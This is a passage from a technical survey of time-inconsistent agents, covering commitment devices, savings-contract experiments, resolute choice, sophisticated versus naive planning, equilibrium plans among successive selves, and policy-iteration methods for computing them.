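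Amador and colleagues prove that a minimum alone is the best device only if the probability density of θ does not fall too steeply over the range where the agent is still free to choose. If the density falls more steeply, the first self can do better by also removing some intermediate options. Many common distributions satisfy the condition, at least for some parameter values, and the agent then needs only an account that it cannot draw on until the later date.

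Some devices also include options that waste money, such as a division of the 100 that adds up to only 95. These options work like penalties, since the spending self can have more now only by giving something up. Amador and colleagues claimed that such waste was unnecessary when θ has only two possible values. Ambrus and Egorov correct this in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showing that the best device can include waste even then, and that the agent can end up wasting money when its need is greatest.

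### Locked accounts and chosen penalties

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people want an account of this kind. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, they surveyed 1,777 of its current or former clients. The new account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, but clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen, except in cases such as a medical emergency. The researchers offered it to a randomly chosen group. A second group received only a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a control group received no visit.

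Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened an account. Women whose survey answers showed a hyperbolic reversal were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, which is some evidence that the account attracted people whose preferences conflicted over time. The difference among men was small and not statistically significant.

After a year, the offer had raised average savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) compared with the control group, or about 80 per cent of the average balance before the experiment. But this estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the difference between clients who received the offer and those who received only a visit could be due to chance. The evidence that the offer led more people to save is firmer. Clients who received it were 10 percentage points more likely than the control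 group, and 6 points more likely than the visit-only group, to increase their balance by more than 20 per cent. After two and a half years, the average gain had shrunk to 33 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

Many of the clients hardly used the device. After a year, half of the accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit, and 6 of the 62 clients who had chosen a target balance had reached it. But those who had chosen a target date seemed content with the restriction. They rolled over 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their date during the year instead of emptying them.

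A locked account does not require anyone to deposit money. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) tested a contract that does, with 913 people from low-income areas near two branches of another Philippine bank. Everyone received a savings plan and a free ordinary account. Half of them, chosen at random, could turn the plan into a contract to make regular deposits, and they chose their own penalty for default, which would go to charity. Another quarter could open a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues designed.

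| Offer | Take-up | Average gain in savings from the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with regular deposits | 27% | 429 pesos |
| Locked account | 42% | 148 pesos |

The contract raised average savings about three times as much as the locked account did, but 55 per cent of those who signed it defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of them defaulted immediately after opening the account, which means few of these clients had gained anything from the contract.

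John thinks many clients defaulted because they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour, and that bad luck is a less likely explanation. Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan, whereas random setbacks should have stopped people at every stage.

The agent in the running example can make the same mistake if it wrongly expects that on day 10 it will value a reward one day away at 0.6 of an immediate one, instead of 0.5. It then expects to value the 15 at 9, so it thinks a penalty of 1.1 will be enough to make it wait. When day 10 comes, it values the 15 at only 7.5, so it takes the 10 and pays the penalty, which leaves it with 8.9. In John's model, even a slight misjudgement of this kind leads the agent to sign a contract it will break. The agent could choose a much larger penalty to be safe, but it would then lose more if an unforeseen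 need forced it to default.

John's survey data fit this explanation. Among people with similar conflicts, those who seemed more aware of their conflict were less likely to sign. If they did sign, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. But awareness is hard to measure, and John had to infer it from answers about temptation and choices over time.

Other devices have had mixed results too. John describes a trial by Giné and colleagues in which Filipino smokers agreed to lose their savings if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the chance of quitting by 3 percentage points, but 66 per cent of those who accepted it failed the test. Penalties work best for agents that can predict how they will act later. A fully naive agent sees no need for a penalty, and a partly naive agent may choose one that costs it money without changing its behaviour.

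### Fixing the threshold of a risk-averse agent

The agent in the coin example could bind itself by having someone remove the gamble before the toss. It could also leave its options open and fix the standard by which it will judge them. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR makes this possible, because it turns the problem into the choice of a threshold s and a policy:

1. For a given s, score every total reward x by uₛ(x) = s − max(s − x, 0)/α, where α is the fraction of outcomes that counts.
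2. Find the policy with the highest average score.
3. Repeat this for other values of s and keep the threshold and policy that give the highest average of all.
4. Use the same s at every later step.

Each unit below the threshold s lowers the score by 1/α, and units above it add nothing. Once s is fixed, the agent maximises the average of a fixed score for complete histories, so its later selves will have no reason to drop the policy.

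In the coin example, α is 0.75 and the best threshold is 4. With this threshold, a total of 0 scores −1.33, a total of 2 scores 1.33, and totals of 4 and 10 both score 4. After tails, the sure 4 scores 4 and the gamble scores (1.33 + 4)/2 = 2.67, so the agent takes the sure 4 as planned. If a later self could choose its own threshold, it would raise it to 10 to evaluate the gamble, which would then be worth 4.67.

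If rewards arrive over several steps, the agent has to remember how far it still is from the threshold. After receiving 1, it needs 3 more. Bäuerle and Ott include this distance in the agent's state, which lets them find the best policy for a whole decision process by planning backwards.

The mean-variance agent can do the same by fixing the mean from which it measures spread. If its plan is to take the sure payment, that mean is 2. If the agent keeps subtracting 0.1 times the squared distance from 2, then after tails the sure 4 scores 3.6 and the gamble scores 2.8, so the agent keeps to its plan.

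It is hard to explain why a later self that can reconsider the threshold should keep it. The threshold of 4 reflects the risk of getting 0 on heads, which no longer exists after tails. Keeping it can also look perverse. After tails, the agent would choose a sure 4 over an even chance of 3.9 or a million, because a million scores no higher than 4.

### Resolve without a device

The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier think that having adopted a good plan can itself be such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view with Gregory Kavka's puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would receive the money in the morning and would not have to drink the toxin to keep it.

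By the afternoon, drinking the toxin gains you nothing. If you know you will refuse for this reason, you can't sincerely intend to drink it, so you won't get the money. Kavka's rules forbid you to arrange a penalty for not drinking or hire a hypnotist.

McClennen and Gauthier answer that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves its concerns, even when this means not choosing the action that best serves them. In the toxin puzzle, people who carry out plans they did well to adopt get a million dollars and a day of illness, while people who always reconsider get nothing from the billionaire. On this view, it is rational to drink the toxin when the afternoon comes. McClennen calls carrying out a plan in this way resolute choice.

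The usual objection is that the self who has to drink gains nothing by it, because the money is already in the bank. Being a resolute person is useful, but that does not show that this particular act makes sense. Many philosophers find the conclusion that one should drink the toxin so implausible that they count it as a reason to reject the theory.

The defence is also weaker for a hyperbolic agent than for someone facing the billionaire. Both of that person's selves want the million, so the afternoon self benefits from being someone who keeps to plans. On day 10 of the running example, the later self has received no such benefit. If it waits for the 15, it gives up 2.5 by its own weights to follow a plan that only its earlier selves preferred.

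The philosopher Michael Bratman puts more weight on how the agent will later see its choice. Suppose someone plans to save for retirement but each month decides to spend the money and start saving the next. If they act on their current preference every month, they will reach retirement with no savings and regret the whole series of choices. Bratman thinks rational planners should take such regret into account and keep to their plan, though he allows that regret is sometimes misguided. In later work, he suggests that the agent may be under rational pressure to change its present preferences. An agent that did so would be revising its objective rather than acting against it.

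Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that this kind of case calls for resolve. Someone browsing the web instead of writing an important memo loses nothing by browsing for one more second, but will miss the deadline by doing this too often. They need to stop early enough, but they don't have to choose the time in advance. This works for goals that can still be met after some lapses, but in the running example a single lapse loses the 15.

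### Personal rules

In Ainslie's account of willpower, the later self has its own reason to follow the first plan. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the account as a bargain between an agent's successive selves, enforced by the agent's predictions about itself. After resisting temptation or giving in to it, an agent can expect to do the same again. Breaking a personal rule, such as never drinking alone, therefore does more harm than the one drink would by itself.

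Suppose the agent in the running example chooses between 10 immediately and 15 a day later, and faces this choice eight times at two-day intervals. If it believes it will repeat its first choice every time, it compares two whole series. Under its hyperbolic weights, always taking the 10 is worth 20.2 and always waiting is worth 20.4, so it waits. With only seven occasions, it would take the 10.

But taking the 10 now and waiting on the other seven occasions would be worth more, 22.9. The rule therefore holds only as long as the agent does not believe it can make just one exception. It also fails if the agent knows which occasion is the last. On that occasion there are no later choices to protect, so the agent will take the 10. Its choice on the seventh occasion can't change this, so it will take the 10 then as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

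Lapses have more effect on an agent that is unsure of its willpower. Bénabou and Tirole (2004) model how such an agent can learn to trust its commitments. It cannot fully recall its past motives, so it has to judge itself by what it did.

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be strong-willed and keep 90 per cent of its commitments, or weak-willed and keep 30 per cent. If it keeps one commitment, the probability that it is strong-willed rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and its chance of keeping the next commitment is also 75 per cent. If it lapses, the probability that it is strong-willed falls to 12.5 per cent, and its chance of keeping the next commitment is 37.5 per cent.

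An agent that predicts its future behaviour from its past behaviour can have an extra reason to resist temptation now. Suppose it will enrol on a valuable course next week only if it thinks it will probably do the work, and a lapse today would make it doubt this enough not to enrol. More is then at stake than today's reward. This reason would be weaker for an agent that remembered its motives perfectly, because it would know whether it had resisted out of strength or only to raise its later confidence.

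Personal rules can also keep an agent in a bad pattern. The LessWrong post describes a man who works late every night because he doesn't trust his later selves to work hard even if he rests now. He would get more done if he slept, but no single self is willing to take the risk.

The post uses a simple model to show that this can happen even when all the selves have the same objective and discount exponentially. Each self holds beliefs about what its successors will do after any history. The agent is "locally rational" if, on the course it actually follows, every self chooses its best action given those beliefs.

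A similar example shows how this can go wrong. At each step, an agent can earn 2, 1 or 0. Every self expects later selves to earn 1 as long as all earlier selves have, and to earn 0 forever if any self has done anything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning 1 at every step is worth 10, while earning 2 once and 0 afterwards is worth 2. Every self therefore earns 1, and its predictions about the next self are correct. Yet all of them would prefer to earn 2 at every step, which would be worth 20.

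The pattern depends on a threat that the later selves might not carry out. As the post acknowledges, they would have little reason to punish a self that ignored the threat. An equilibrium plan must be the best choice for each self after every possible history, which rules out this particular threat. But the post argues against ruling out all such threats, because real people sometimes carry out punishments that no longer benefit them.

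The post itself proposes that agents rarely work through these predictions. On this view, a recovering alcoholic stays sober because sobriety has become part of who she is, and her later selves can rely on that identity without calculating what the others will do. The post offers this as a conjecture and does not prove that such identities exist for a general class of agents.

### Why the first self's objective should rule

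Penalties, fixed thresholds and resolutions help the agent carry out its first plan, but they don't show that it should. The first self has the advantage of acting early, and a self with bad intentions would have it too. Someone who borrows for a week of pleasure also binds later selves, who have to repay the debt. Strotz asked whether a man should be allowed to sell himself into bondage to satisfy an immediate desire, and noted that the common law has refused to enforce many contracts of this kind.

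Strotz suggested deciding which self should prevail by how far away the consequences are. In 1955, Mr Smith was probably as good a judge as anyone of how to divide his resources between 1960 and 1970. Leaving risk aside, Strotz would therefore have let him bind himself, as long as the binding began a couple of years later. He was more worried about decisions that bring a benefit now at the expense of the future. By this test, the day-0 self in the running example should prevail over the day-10 self. The model of commitment and flexibility similarly assumes that the first self, which has nothing to spend yet, does not apply β to savings.

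With hyperbolic weights, it is harder to say which selves are far enough from the rewards to judge. If the later reward were 13 instead of 15, the agent would plan to wait for it through day 7 but would prefer the 10 from day 8 onwards. The day-8 self already disagrees with the day-0 self, even though it is not about to receive anything. If a self has authority because it is far from the rewards, it is not obvious on which day that authority ends.

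Strotz's test does not help with the coin, because the conflict there has nothing to do with delay. The first self can argue that it chose with both results in view, and the later self can object that one of them did not happen. An agent that shares Machina's view of past risks has a reason to keep the sure 4, while one that cares only about what can still happen will reset its threshold and gamble unless something prevents it.

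## What does an agent do that plans around its later selves?

An agent that can't bind its later selves, and doesn't trust itself to keep a resolution, can still predict what those selves will do. It can then rule out every plan that a later self would abandon and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz called the strategy of consistent planning. Economists call such an agent sophisticated, a term that Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits to Robert Pollak.

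In the running example, a sophisticated agent knows on day 0 that its day-10 self will take the 10 rather than wait a day for the 15. Suppose someone offers it a guaranteed 12 on day 11 in place of that choice. By its day-0 weights, the 15 is worth 1.25, the 12 is worth 1.00 and the 10 is worth 0.91. The sophisticated agent accepts, because it prefers the 12 to the 10 it would otherwise get. A naive agent refuses because it expects to get the 15, and it ends up with the 10.

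### Each time step as a player

Lattimore and Hutter describe the sophisticated agent's problem as a game with one player for each time step. The player at step k chooses only the action at that step and ranks outcomes by the weights the agent has then. If the game has a last step, one can solve it by backward induction:

1. Find the last player's best action after every possible history.
2. Taking those actions as given, find the best action for the player before.
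3. Continue in this way back to the first player.

In one example, the first self gives the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. The second self gives the rewards at steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. At step 1, the first self can collect 4 and stop, or collect 1 and continue. If it continues, the second self can collect 3 at step 2, or collect 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

| Course of action | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
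|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no choice to make |
| Continue, then take 3 at once | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait for the 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self prefers to continue and have the second self wait, which it values at 9. But the second self would take the 3 immediately, so continuing is worth only 5 to the first self, and it stops for a sure 8. A naive agent continues, expecting 9, and gets 5. If the first self could bind the second to wait, it would get 9 by its own weights instead of the 8 it gets by stopping.

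The method also works for conflicts unrelated to discounting. In the coin example, the agent that maximises the average of its worst 75 per cent of outcomes plans to take a sure 4 after tails but gambles when tails comes up. A sophisticated agent therefore values its position before the toss at 0.67, the value of gambling after tails, rather than 1.33, the value of taking the sure 4. It would accept a sure payment of 1 to give up the game, while a naive agent would refuse.

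The solution of such a game is an equilibrium plan. At every history, including those the plan never reaches, the planned action is best for the self acting then, given that all later selves follow the plan.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for a consistent agent, the game's equilibrium plans have the same value as the agent's ordinary optimal plan. An inconsistent agent's equilibrium plan may not be optimal under any single set of weights. Finding that plan also requires the agent to know in advance exactly what weights it will have at every later step.

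### Strotz's solution and Pollak's correction

Strotz tried to solve this problem for a person who consumes a stock of goods in continuous time. He considered a self that controls consumption only during a very short interval and held consumption before and after the interval fixed. This also fixes the total consumed within the interval, so the self can decide only how to spread it over the interval.

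For that decision, the only relevant feature of the discount function is how steeply it falls at a delay of zero. Strotz concluded that a person who plans consistently behaves like an exponential discounter with weights kᵗ, where

ln k = λ′(0)

and λ′(0) is the slope of the true discount function at the present moment. On a graph, kᵗ is the exponential curve that touches the true discount function at the present moment. For a person with weights of 1/(1 + delay), the slope is −1, so the person would discount everything by e^(−delay), even though the true weights fall much more slowly at long delays.

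According to Tyson, Pollak found in 1968 that this analysis was defective, and a long debate followed about what equilibrium among selves should mean. The analysis wrongly holds later consumption fixed. A self can consume more now and leave less for its later selves, which will adjust to what they inherit. It therefore has to decide how much to leave them, which depends on the weight it gives to the whole future and not only on the slope at the present moment.

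Suppose a person has 100 units to consume over three years, gets satisfaction equal to the logarithm of consumption, and weights that satisfaction by 1/(1 + delay in years). If each later self consumes a set proportion of what it inherits, leaving 1 per cent more raises consumption at every later moment by 1 per cent. The person then does best to consume at a rate equal to the stock divided by the total weight of the remaining time. At the start, this total is ln 4, or 1.39, which gives a rate of 72 units a year.

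Strotz's rule gives an initial rate of 105 and leaves the person with about 33 units after one year. In equilibrium, the person would start at 72 and have 45 left. A naive person would do the same, in line with Pollak's finding that foresight makes no difference when satisfaction is logarithmic.

In a footnote, Strotz distinguished two versions of the problem in which time passes in separate periods. In the first, each period's self chooses only that period's consumption. In the second, the person decides every second period how much to consume over two periods and how to divide it between them. Strotz thought that only the second version was comparable to his continuous model and that the first looked more complex and less fruitful. Lattimore and Hutter's game follows the first version, with one player for each step.

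### Does an equilibrium plan always exist?

In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari examined whether there is always a plan that the later selves will follow. If there is a last step and each self has finitely many actions, backward induction always produces one. But if a self can choose from a continuous range, it may have no best action.

The penalty contract from the running example illustrates the difficulty. The day-10 self waits for the 15 if the penalty for taking the 10 is above 2.5, and is indifferent if the penalty is exactly 2.5. Suppose the day-0 self must pay a fee of 1 per cent of the penalty, and so wants the smallest penalty that works. If the day-10 self takes the 10 when indifferent, there is no smallest penalty that works, because 2.5 fails and for any penalty above 2.5 there is a smaller one that also works and has a lower fee.

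In this case, the problem disappears if the later self settles ties in the earlier self's favour, because a penalty of 2.5 is then best. This is harder to arrange when several earlier selves want the same tie settled differently. Lattimore and Hutter credit the early work on continuous time, up to Steven Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980), with a partial positive answer to whether consistent plans exist.

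Their own theorem covers an agent that acts in separate steps, possibly forever. At least one equilibrium plan exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and, for every set of weights the agent uses, the expected value of rewards after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. The last condition holds if each set of weights has a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so for them the theorem applies only in environments where rewards eventually dwindle.

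The proof proceeds through a series of shorter games:

1. Change the environment so that it pays nothing after step n. Backward induction then gives an equilibrium plan for this shorter game. Do this for every n.
2. There are only finitely many ways to act at the first step, so infinitely many of these plans agree there. Among those, infinitely many also agree at the second step, and so on. Following the agreement from step to step defines a single plan for the endless game.
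3. Suppose some self could gain by departing from this plan. Because late rewards hardly matter to it, it could also gain by departing from one of the matching plans in a long enough shorter game. But those plans are equilibria, so this is impossible.

### More than one equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter return to the agent with a two-step horizon, whose reward for stopping rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The naive version of this agent never stops. The sophisticated version has exactly two equilibrium plans: stop at every odd-numbered step or at every even-numbered step.

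Under the odd-step plan, the first self stops and collects 1/2. If it continued, the second self would continue too, and the agent would stop at step 3, which is beyond the first self's horizon. If the agent did reach step 2, the second self would continue, because the third self would then collect 3/4, more than the 2/3 available immediately. The same reasoning applies at every later pair of steps and to the even-step plan.

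The two plans bring different rewards, 1/2 at step 1 and 2/3 at step 2. Shortening the game doesn't determine which plan is right. Backward induction gives the even-step plan if rewards stop after step 10 and the odd-step plan if they stop after step 11. The solution keeps alternating as the last step moves further away.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose between the plans because it moves first, and that it should continue to get the 2/3. But this works only if the second self follows the even-step plan. The second self prefers the odd-step plan, under which it would continue and get 3/4 at step 3, so it has no obvious reason to go along with the first self's choice.

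The equilibrium plan is unique if no self is ever indifferent between two plans. If selves are sometimes indifferent, the equilibria may be equally good for every self, provided that whenever one self is indifferent between two plans, all the others are too. The first condition fails for the two-step agent because each self is indifferent between plans that differ only beyond its horizon. Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little work on how the selves might settle on one equilibrium, and consider this gap another reason to give an agent consistent weights.

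### When foresight helps and when it hurts

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin compared naive and sophisticated agents in two cases. In both, the agent has four chances to act and must act exactly once. Each self counts anything that happens later at half its value, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

In the first case, the agent has to do an unpleasant task, with a disutility of 3, 5, 8 or 13 depending on the step at which it acts.

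| Step | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting, as the naive agent sees it | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | must act | must act |

The naive agent always expects to do the task at the next step, because half the next step's cost is less than the full cost of acting now. It delays three times and does the task at a cost of 13. The sophisticated agent works backwards. It would wait at step 3, so at step 2 it knows that waiting would lead to a cost of 13, which it counts as 6.5. It therefore acts at step 2, at a cost of 5. At step 1 it foresees this and leaves the task for step 2. Foresight keeps the agent from waiting until the cost is 13, but the agent still delays past step 1, when the cost was 3.

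In the second case, the agent can enjoy one treat, worth 3, 5, 8 or 13 depending on when it takes it.

| Step | Value of the treat now | Value of waiting, as the naive agent sees it | Value of waiting, as the sophisticated agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | takes it | takes it |

Here the naive agent waits for the treat worth 13 until step 3, when it gives in and takes the 8. The sophisticated agent knows it would give in at step 3, so waiting at step 2 is worth only half of 8, and it would take the 5. Waiting at step 1 is therefore worth only half of 5, so it takes the 3.

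Foresight makes the agent act earlier in both cases. It does the task sooner because it sees that its later selves would delay too long. It takes the treat sooner because it sees that its later selves won't be patient, so it has less to gain by waiting.

In the second case, foresight leaves the sophisticated agent's first self worse off, even by its own weights. It gets 3, while the naive agent's first self gets a later 8 that it counts as 4. No self makes a mistake. The first self would rather wait until step 3 than take the 3 now, but it can't rely on the second self to wait, because the second self would take the 5 over a later 8 that it counts as 4. A binding device would let the first self commit to waiting.

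Because of these cases, it matters which assumption fits real people. Tyson thinks that applied economists adopted the assumption of foresight with too little argument. He traces the habit to a 1997 paper in which David Laibson called the assumption standard practice and cited three theoretical works that did not address whether it suited any particular application. Laibson did offer some evidence. He noted that people put much of their wealth into houses, pensions and other assets that are hard to sell, as if to restrain their later selves.

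Tyson replies that people have other reasons to buy a house. He adds that governments and employers may have designed tax-favoured pensions as incentives for people who don't restrain themselves. He expects a satisfactory account of human behaviour to combine both assumptions. Such an account would fit the partly naive Philippine savers who chose penalties too small to work.

### Equilibrium in continuous time

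When time is continuous, a single self controls only an instant, and changing what the agent does for an instant has no effect on its total reward. A useful definition therefore has to let the self depart from the plan for a short time and ask how fast it gains. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, use a definition of this kind. Let J(t, x; π) be the value of policy π to the self at time t in state x, and let π′ be a policy that does something else for a time ε and then returns to π. The policy π is an equilibrium if, for every t, every x and every such departure,

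limsup [J(t, x; π′) − J(t, x; π)] / ε ≤ 0 as ε shrinks to 0.

The limsup is the highest value that the ratio keeps approaching as ε shrinks. Dividing by ε turns the gain into a rate, so the condition is that no self can gain at a positive rate by departing. This still allows a self to gain from a departure if the gain shrinks faster than the departure's length, so the definition is slightly weaker than the one for separate steps.

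Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci developed this approach for discrete time in 2014, and Björk, Mariana Khapko and Murgoci extended it to continuous time in 2017. They characterise the equilibrium by a system of equations that extends the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the usual equation for optimal control.

A consistent agent needs only one number for each date and state, the value of continuing from there, because all its selves agree on that value. An inconsistent agent also has to know how each earlier self would value the same continuation. The extended system therefore contains auxiliary functions that depend on both the date and state of the self doing the valuing and the date and state from which the agent continues.

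Huang and colleagues note that researchers have usually solved such systems one problem at a time, by guessing the form of the solution. This can produce an explicit formula for mean-variance investors, but most other problems require a general computational method.

### Why policy iteration can go round in circles

Policy iteration is a common method for consistent agents. It starts with a guess about the value of continuing from each state, finds the best action given that guess, calculates the true value of always acting that way, and repeats. Each round produces a policy at least as good as the last, so the values rise towards the optimum.

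One can follow the same steps for an inconsistent agent by treating each guess as a prediction about its later selves. But Huang and colleagues explain that the usual proof then fails, because the best response to one prediction may not be an improvement once all the selves adopt it, and because no optimal value is known in advance to exist for the calculations to approach.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, give an example with two states in which the method never settles. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment whose next state depends only on the present state and action. One can picture their example as a leaking roof. The leak costs the agent 2 at every step until it repairs the roof, and the repair costs another 4 at the step when the agent makes it. The weight on costs k steps ahead is

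½ × 0.99ᵏ + ½ × 0.01ᵏ.

The agent therefore gives costs one step ahead half their full weight, but reduces that weight by only about 1 or 2 per cent for each further step. This is close to the discounting in O'Donoghue and Rabin's cases.

Suppose for the moment that each self must either repair the roof or leave it. Policy iteration then goes as follows:

1. If later selves never repair the roof, leaving it costs 2 now and about 99 in discounted later costs. Repairing it costs 6, so the present self repairs it.
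2. If every self repairs the roof when it finds it leaking, leaving it costs 2 now and half of 6 later, a total of 5. The present self leaves it.
3. If every self leaves the roof, the calculation is back at the first step.

No equilibrium exists in which every self takes the same action with certainty. Cao and Wang cite Bayraktar and colleagues (2025) to show that equilibria without randomisation may not exist even with finitely many states. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because their plans can depend on the whole history, including the date. Repairing the roof at every third step, if it still leaks, is an equilibrium plan. Waiting would cost the self whose turn it is about 6.9, but it costs the two selves before it about 5.9 and 5.0, so only the self whose turn it is prefers to pay 6 for the repair. There are three such plans, one for each possible first repair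 date.

There is also an equilibrium in which every self repairs the roof with the same probability, about 0.485. Waiting and repairing then both cost 6, so no self can gain by changing its probability.

### Rewarding randomness

Since some equilibria require random choices, researchers often let policies specify probabilities over actions, and they add a small reward for randomness. This technique, called entropy regularisation, adds λ times the entropy of the agent's choice to its reward at each step. The best response then has a simple form: the probability density of an action a is proportional to

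exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the value to the present self of taking a and then letting the later selves follow the plan. Better actions are more likely, and the smaller λ is, the more the probability concentrates on the best ones.

The entropy term makes the present self's action probabilities change smoothly with its prediction about later selves, whereas without the term a tiny change in that prediction can make it switch from one action to another. Cao and Wang can therefore use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some prediction matches the behaviour it leads to, which makes it an equilibrium of the regularised problem. They then let λ shrink to zero and show that some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem, which may involve random choices.

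Bayraktar and colleagues had used the same approach for finitely many states. Cao and Wang extend it to an endless list of states and to rewards without an upper limit, and they let the objective depend on the date and state from which the agent evaluates its plan. They assume that:

- the discount weights have a finite sum;
- rewards don't grow too fast from one state to the next in the list;
- the process doesn't drift too readily towards the states where rewards are extreme;
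- rewards and transitions change smoothly with the action.

These results establish existence, but they don't provide a way to find the equilibrium. For that, Cao and Wang study policy iteration with the entropy term. They prove that it converges if the discount weights are a mixture of exponential ones and the largest discount factor in the mixture, ρ, is small enough. Each round then multiplies the remaining error by at most

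θ = ρC₁ / (λ(1 − ρC₀)),

where C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on the problem, and both ρC₀ and θ have to be below 1. After n rounds, the most that any self could gain by departing from the computed policy, measured relative to the size of rewards in its state, is at most a constant times

λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θⁿ⁻¹ × (initial error).

The first term is the distortion from the entropy reward, and the second is the error from stopping after n rounds. A smaller λ reduces the distortion but raises θ, which slows convergence. If λ is too small for a given discount function, θ reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer applies.

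Cao and Wang tested the method on a problem with six states, λ = 2.5 and discount factors of 0.85 and 0.10, weighted equally. The change from one round to the next shrank at a roughly constant rate, as the theorem predicts. They present the problem as a case of strong discounting but don't calculate the constants, so the test doesn't show how close the theorem's condition comes to the true limit.

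The leaking roof is their example of weak discounting. With λ = 0.01, policy iteration ends up alternating between two values, about −3.04 and about −51, for what follows if the roof still leaks at the next step. The regularised problem has only one equilibrium of this form, with a value of about −3.998. Near this equilibrium, each round multiplies an error by more than ten, so policy iteration moves away from the equilibrium even when it starts very close.

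### A fixed end date

Policy iteration is more reliable if there is a last date. With separate steps, the last self's best action doesn't depend on any other self's, so the first round finds it. The second round finds the best action for the self before it, and so on back to the start. The roof causes trouble because it has no last step to start from.

Huang and colleagues prove a corresponding result in continuous time for an agent with a fixed end date and an entropy reward. The agent may discount in any smooth way, its rewards may depend on the date and state from which it evaluates its plan, and its objective may include a non-linear function of an expected outcome, as the mean-variance objective does. The proof shows that successive rounds get closer to each other at an exponential rate, so they converge to a limit, and that this limit gives an equilibrium. This argument does not rely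 on improvement. The method can start from any sufficiently smooth guess, whereas an earlier result by Dai and colleagues for mean-variance investors required a starting policy close to the equilibrium.

The main restriction is that the agent can influence only the average direction in which the state moves, not the size of the random movements around it. This rules out the standard portfolio problem, where an investor who buys more shares also takes on more risk. The theorem also requires that the functions describing the environment be bounded and smooth, and that the random movements never vanish in any direction.

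Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, let the agent control its risk as well. They avoid the entropy term because it changes the problem, and it is not known in such cases whether a small λ gives a good approximation. Their policies therefore choose a definite action at each date and state. The algorithm learns from experience, without being told the equations that govern the environment, and alternates between two stages:

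1. Hold the auxiliary functions fixed. The conflict between selves then enters only as a correction to the reward, so the problem becomes an ordinary consistent one. The program adjusts its policy in the direction that raises this corrected reward, a method known as policy gradient.
2. Hold the policy fixed and update the auxiliary functions until they match what the policy actually brings about.

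At an equilibrium, neither stage of the algorithm changes anything. Guo and colleagues prove that their iterations for the auxiliary functions converge, under conditions on how smooth the environment is and how fast rewards can grow. They do this by dividing the period into short intervals and working back from the last one. The evidence for the algorithm as a whole comes from two financial problems whose solutions were already at least partly known.

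The first problem involves a mean-variance investor. After 10,000 training episodes, the learned policy and its value were close to the true equilibrium, and the algorithm was faster, more accurate and more stable than one with random policies and an entropy reward. But Guo and colleagues had given the algorithm formulas of the same form as the true solution, so it only had to learn the parameters. The second problem involves an investor who tracks a target and discounts non-exponentially. For this problem, they used neural networks whose structure reflected what was known about the solution. The algorithm again came close to the equilibrium, but its results varied noticeably more between training runs than when the investor discounted exponentially.

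## Which objectives avoid the conflict, and what do they give up?

An agent that plans around its later selves faces a game that may be hard to solve and may have several solutions. It can avoid the game by having an objective on which all its selves agree. Examples include an exponentially discounted sum and any fixed utility over complete histories. Many other such objectives define today's value in terms of tomorrow's.

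### Building today's value from tomorrow's

Write Vₜ for the value an agent gives to everything from step t onwards, and rₜ for its reward at that step. A recursive objective has the form

Vₜ = W(rₜ, Vₜ₊₁),

where W is a fixed function that rises whenever either of its inputs rises. Exponential discounting is the case W = r + δV.

With such an objective, the agent has no reason to drop an optimal plan, because a continuation with a higher value at a later step also has a higher value at every earlier step. The hyperbolic agent in the running example has no such function W, because a chain of increasing functions preserves rankings, and the agent's ranking on day 10 is the opposite of its ranking on day 0.

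W can be nonlinear in V, as in W = r + 20 ln(1 + V/20). On day 10 of the running example, waiting for the 15 is then worth 20 ln(1.75) = 11.2, so the agent waits. If the rewards were 100 and 150 instead of 10 and 15, waiting would be worth only 42.8, and the agent would take the 100. The agent is therefore patient about small rewards and impatient about large ones. Its preferences are still consistent, because on every earlier day it ranks the options as it will on day 10. This objective gives up additivity, since the weight it puts on a later reward depends on what else the agent will receive.

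If the next step is uncertain, the agent first has to reduce its possible values to one number:

Vₜ = W(rₜ, μ(Vₜ₊₁)).

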